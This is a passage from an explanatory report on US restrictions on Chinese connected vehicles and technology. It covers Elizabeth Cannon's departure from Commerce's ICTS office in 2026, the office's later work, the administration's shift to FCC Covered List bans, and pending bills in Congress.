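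Congress may also leave less room for such partnerships. *Protecting America from Chinese Cars Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) describes a bill that would bar connected vehicles from entering the country if Chinese companies owned more than 15% of the manufacturer, unless it obtained a specific authorization. Cannon acknowledged "a lot of opposition" in Congress to Chinese companies building cars in the United States. But not every senator wants the broadest ban. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted substantial changes to another bill, the Connected Vehicle Security Act.

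### Competitiveness, allies and Tesla

The Wire China's interviewer asked Cannon whether restrictions could leave American carmakers less competitive abroad, given that auto executives now say Chinese cars have better technology. She did not dispute the quality of the cars. She said her office had hoped that allies would adopt similar controls, so that American and allied companies would not have to compete against China in those markets.

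By 2026, this had largely failed. Cannon said that Canada had gone from considering a ban on Chinese electric vehicles to admitting some of them. Senator Slotkin's office put the number at tens of thousands under a tariff deal announced in January 2026, and said Chinese vehicles had about 15% of the Mexican market. The European Union imposed large tariffs, but tariffs raise a car's price without changing who controls its software. Cannon conceded that "generally we have not seen the response we were hoping to see", and partly blamed the Trump administration's dealings with allies.

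In her answer, Cannon explains the original plan but not what American carmakers should do without it. They still face Chinese competitors in most foreign markets, and the rule limits the Chinese technology they can use at home. Joint ventures would help only partly, because under her proposal the Chinese partner would supply the frame and someone else would have to supply the software that makes many Chinese cars attractive.

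The interviewer also asked why the United States could not admit Chinese cars if China admits Tesla. Cannon replied that China does not let foreign carmakers operate freely. She said they must keep vehicle data inside the country, give the government encryption keys, and do without some of the data they need for fully effective autonomous driving. She also said she understood that China limits where Teslas can go.

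This is a good answer to anyone who thinks China's market is fully open. But it also supports the interviewer's point that a government worried about foreign cars can admit them under conditions. Cannon noted that the United States can do something similar through specific authorizations. China admits Tesla with restrictions, though, while the American rule bans a Chinese carmaker's connected cars by default unless Commerce makes an exception. Her argument about supplier access gives a reason for the stricter approach, although she did not make this connection in the interview: storing data locally would not stop a manufacturer from sending a harmful update.

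MEMA, the trade association for parts suppliers, objected to Commerce in late 2024 that global teams develop software and hardware together. Eckert reported that it asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code". Cannon did not answer that question in her general remarks about reducing unintended impacts. Under the final rule, a company can ask for an advisory opinion, but it first has to find out where its code came from.

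Critics have also called restrictions on Chinese cars protectionism. China's commerce ministry used the term for the 2024 proposal, according to AFP, and Techdirt's *Automakers Pressure Congress To Ban Chinese EVs To ‘Protect Privacy’* (2026) made a similar charge against the later bills in Congress. Cannon has given security reasons for the restrictions, but other officials also spoke about industry. In the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement of the final rule, Biden's economic adviser Lael Brainard said China was "trying to dominate the future of the auto industry".

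The rule's treatment of American companies is the best evidence that it was not simply protection for Detroit. In the first half of 2024, GM sold about 22,000 Chinese-built Buick Envisions in the United States and Ford sold 17,500 Nautiluses. Cannon said at the time that production in China for the American market would have to move elsewhere. GM now plans to build the Envision in Kansas from 2028, which would remove the security concern about the Chinese factory and bring production to the United States.

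## Why she left, and what followed

Cannon had resigned as head of OICTS by 23 January 2026. She and the unnamed people who first told reporters about her resignation agree that she left because her superiors wanted a political appointee in the post. It is less clear how much her departure had to do with the trade truce that the United States and China had reached the previous autumn.

### The first reports

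On 23 January, Freifeld and Shepardson, citing "people familiar with the matter", reported for Reuters that the Trump administration had pushed Cannon out. The sources said she had resigned and would probably leave on 20 February. Two of them said the department would otherwise have reassigned her, and that the administration planned to give her job to a political appointee.

"Pushed out" and "resigned" can both be accurate if she had to choose between a different job and leaving. *Senators question why U.S. agency pushed out officials working on Chinese threats*, a later Reuters story by Shepardson, used the phrase "had agreed to resign", which also suggests that the idea was not hers.

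Freifeld and Shepardson linked her departure to the truce mainly through context. They reported that Commerce had paused restrictions on trade with China, including the planned rule on trucks. On 9 January, it had withdrawn the drone proposal, months after sending it to the White House for review. But they quoted nobody who said the truce was why Cannon had to go.

They also named three other senior officials who had left BIS. One of them, the export-control veteran Matthew Borman, was forced out in the spring of 2025, months before the truce. The truce therefore cannot explain all the turnover among the bureau's experienced staff.

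According to Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, the Wall Street Journal reported the same day that the administration had pushed out two officials from the office. It called these "the latest dismissals of key personnel" working on security issues tied to Beijing. The second official was one of Cannon's deputies, whom the department had placed on administrative leave shortly before Cannon resigned.

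BIS responded in a statement that it was committed to using its ICTS powers and that "recent staffing changes" would "strengthen the Office". In the statement, the bureau did not give a reason for the changes or deny that it had forced Cannon out.

Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Cannon would be hard to replace and that the government needed expertise like hers even during a détente. Sherman, who had worked on a Justice Department data-security program, warned that delay would be costly because foreign equipment is hard to remove once companies depend on it. He noted that many rural telephone companies were still using Huawei and ZTE equipment years into a federal program to replace it.

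Sherman saw the departures as part of a wider weakening of national-security agencies. His examples include staff cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency and in the Justice Department's National Security Division. So general downsizing may have contributed to the office's troubles, along with any wish to avoid offending Beijing.

### Letters from Congress

Democrats in Congress then sent two letters to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the first, dated 6 February, Rep. Debbie Dingell of Michigan asked why the department had removed the office's leaders and whether it had since paused or narrowed any investigations, rules or enforcement. She also asked whether the department still planned to regulate heavy trucks and buses, and requested answers by 13 February (Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell, 2026).

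Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner wrote on 11 February to ask who had ordered the dismissals, who was now running the office and whether its work had suffered, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Warner Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on Reportedly Pushing Out Key Officials* (2026). They noted that the expected rules on drones and on trucks and buses had not appeared. They called this a "fact pattern that could indicate" an attempt to "appease President Xi Jinping".

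The letters show that the departures worried members of Congress, but they add little evidence about why Cannon left. Dingell cited only the Wall Street Journal article for the departures, and the senators also relied on "public reporting". They suggested appeasement because of the timing, and presented this as an inference.

The drone example is also weaker than it looks, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had blocked new foreign-made drone models on 22 December, more than two weeks before Commerce withdrew its own plan. The administration was therefore still restricting Chinese drones, but no longer through Cannon's office.

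No reply from Commerce to either letter has come to light.

### Cannon's account

In a June 2026 interview with The Wire China, Cannon gave her own explanation for leaving. She said she had been the only official at her level who was not a Senate-confirmed political appointee, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS under Trump, "decided that he would rather have a political person in that position". She expected the post to remain political under future presidents of either party.

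BIS offered Cannon another job in the senior executive service, the top rank of the career civil service, but she said it did not fit her career goals. The offer and her refusal closely match what Reuters' sources had said in January about a reassignment and a political successor. Cannon had direct knowledge of the offer, so this part is well supported.

The interviewer then asked whether her departure was related to a softer policy on China. Cannon neither confirmed nor dismissed this. She said BIS was struggling to use its powers without upsetting the truce, and that it was "understandable" for Kessler to want someone who fully supported the administration and the détente. She said she "would have preferred to have been more aggressive", and described the resulting tension as "respectful".

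Her answer suggests that the truce made political loyalty more important in the job. Trump and Xi had met in South Korea in October 2025, and both governments had suspended their latest trade measures. A new ICTS rule against China could have endangered the truce. Cannon said the administration feared that China would respond by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals that many motors and electronic devices need. A director who wanted to move faster would have been a problem for an under secretary trying to prevent those restrictions.

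However, she did not say that Kessler gave the truce as his reason. Her view of his motives is an informed guess, and he has not published his own account. He could also have wanted a political appointee simply because political appointees held the equivalent posts.

Cannon also had reason to be tactful, because she now represents companies that may need decisions from BIS, which Kessler still led in November 2026. She might have played down a bitter dispute. She did not mention her deputy in the interview, which The Wire China had condensed. The deputy's leave is the hardest fact to explain if the change from a career director to a political one was routine.

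Cannon most likely left because Kessler wanted political control of the office and the truce made him want it more. The evidence does not show that he removed her because of a particular rule or at Beijing's request.

Hogan Lovells announced on 14 April that Cannon had joined its international trade and investment practice, according to Rodgers (2026), in *Ex-Commerce Dept. Leader Joins Hogan Lovells In DC*. This was less than eight weeks after her expected last day in government. The firm advises clients on the vehicle rule she oversaw.

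### The office under Katelyn Christ

By May 2026, BIS listed Katelyn Christ as the office's executive director and the deputy director's post as vacant. Christ still held the job in November. She was a senior adviser at BIS in early 2022, after working at the National Security Council, the Treasury's sanctions office and the House Financial Services Committee, according to *Katelyn Christ* (2022), a profile from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. BIS does not say whether she is a political appointee, but Cannon's remark in June that there would "continue to be a political person" in the post implies that she is.

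BIS announced no new ICTS bans between Cannon's departure and mid-November 2026, but the office kept working on the vehicle rule. Its main new measure was BIS's *General Authorization No. 3* (2026), issued on 18 June, which set up a registry of approved suppliers.

Before the registry, a parts supplier could not ask BIS for a specific authorization itself. A carmaker or importer had to apply, and the approval covered only the supplier's dealings with that customer, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule*. A company selling the same cellular module to five carmakers might therefore have needed five applications. Now it can apply once, for itself or for a particular product, and eligible customers can rely on the authorization. The authorization does not change the rule's prohibitions.

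On the same day, the office narrowed a permission for short-term imports so that it covers only testing, as Cannon's new colleagues at Hogan Lovells explained in *US OICTS creates approved supplier list for connected vehicle supply chains*. The office also gave companies more flexibility with vehicles for sporting events.

These measures show that the office stayed open and kept its best-known rule. Sherman called the office "gutted" in February, which was too strong if he meant that it could no longer function. But the measures only help companies comply with Biden-era restrictions.

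### Why drones and routers went to the FCC

The FCC, meanwhile, restricted several products that Cannon's office had been considering regulating. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) notes that Commerce had been preparing rules on both drones and small office and home routers. The FCC acted on drones in December 2025, on consumer routers in March 2026, and on power inverters and advanced robots in July.

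The FCC has this power because most electronic devices give off radio energy and need its authorization before anyone can sell them in the United States. Goel, Inman and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight explain the process in *Tip of the Spear* (2026):

1. National-security officials decide that a type of equipment poses an unacceptable risk.
2. The FCC puts it on its Covered List, usually by the next business day, without reconsidering their finding.
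3. New models of that equipment can no longer get authorization. Models that already have it can generally stay on sale, unless the FCC later restricts them too.
4. A manufacturer can seek a "conditional approval" from the Departments of War and Homeland Security, which exempts its product.

The recent entries cover equipment produced in any foreign country, so a new router from Taiwan needs an exemption just as one from China does. An ICTS rule, by contrast, must identify a foreign adversary.

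Cannon told The Wire China that this difference was "a large part" of why the administration was using the FCC. She said the truce made officials reluctant to be "so direct and pointed" about China. They could first restrict all foreign manufacturers, then use approvals to let most of them back in. If the government approved the Taiwanese router but not the Chinese one, the result would resemble a ban on Chinese routers, without a rule that named China.

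Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* supports part of her explanation. It says that on paper the restrictions don't single out any country, but that they are "widely understood" to target Chinese technology. Cannon was still in office when the FCC acted on drones but had probably left before it acted on routers, so she may have been interpreting the later decisions from outside.

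There are other good reasons to use the FCC. Goel and colleagues emphasize its broad reach, speed and flexibility, and the difficulty of challenging its decisions in court. The vehicle rule took more than ten months to go from advance notice to final text, while the FCC can update its list in a day once security officials make their finding. Congress had also set a deadline for a decision on certain drones.

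Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026) reports speculation among lawyers that OICTS was too slow because it tried to write careful, narrow rules. Cannon had presented this care as a strength. The administration may also want more than protection from China. Covington's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026) reports that officials justified the router restrictions partly by the danger of supply disruptions. Dependence on imports from friendly countries can create that danger too.

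The FCC's approach can block products with no connection to a foreign adversary, and manufacturers must then seek exemptions while trying to stay in business. In August, the FCC narrowed the restrictions on inverters that it had imposed only the month before (Casper, 2026, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*). Cars remain Commerce's responsibility because the administration excluded connected vehicles from the FCC's entry on robots.

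Cannon took the FCC's activity as evidence that the administration still cared about the risks of connected technology. She expected more regulations affecting China, but only "very selective and judicious" ones, and said much depended on that year's meetings between Trump and Xi. She also thought the administration should agree on a list of priority technologies and a common way to judge their risks, which to her knowledge it had not done. Her office had published a table of 16 priority areas in 2024.

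OICTS could still regain its leading role. The lawyers writing in Law360 think lawsuits and industry opposition might weaken the FCC's program, because the agency appears to be stretching its legal powers. They also cite an August 2026 report by the House committee on competition with China, which concluded that FCC rules alone could not stop the threats it identified from Chinese telecommunications companies.

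### Bills in Congress

OICTS still draws its main powers from the 2019 executive order, which a president could revoke. The *Connected Vehicle National Security Review Act*, a Senate bill introduced in June 2025 while Cannon was still director, would establish the office by statute, so a president would need Congress's agreement to abolish it. Even then, the office could be inactive if its leaders chose not to issue rules.

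The Connected Vehicle Security Act would instead write restrictions on Chinese vehicles into law, making it harder for a president to trade them away in negotiations with Beijing. Its sponsors include Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, who promoted it together on Fox News in May 2026. No record has been found of either bill becoming law.
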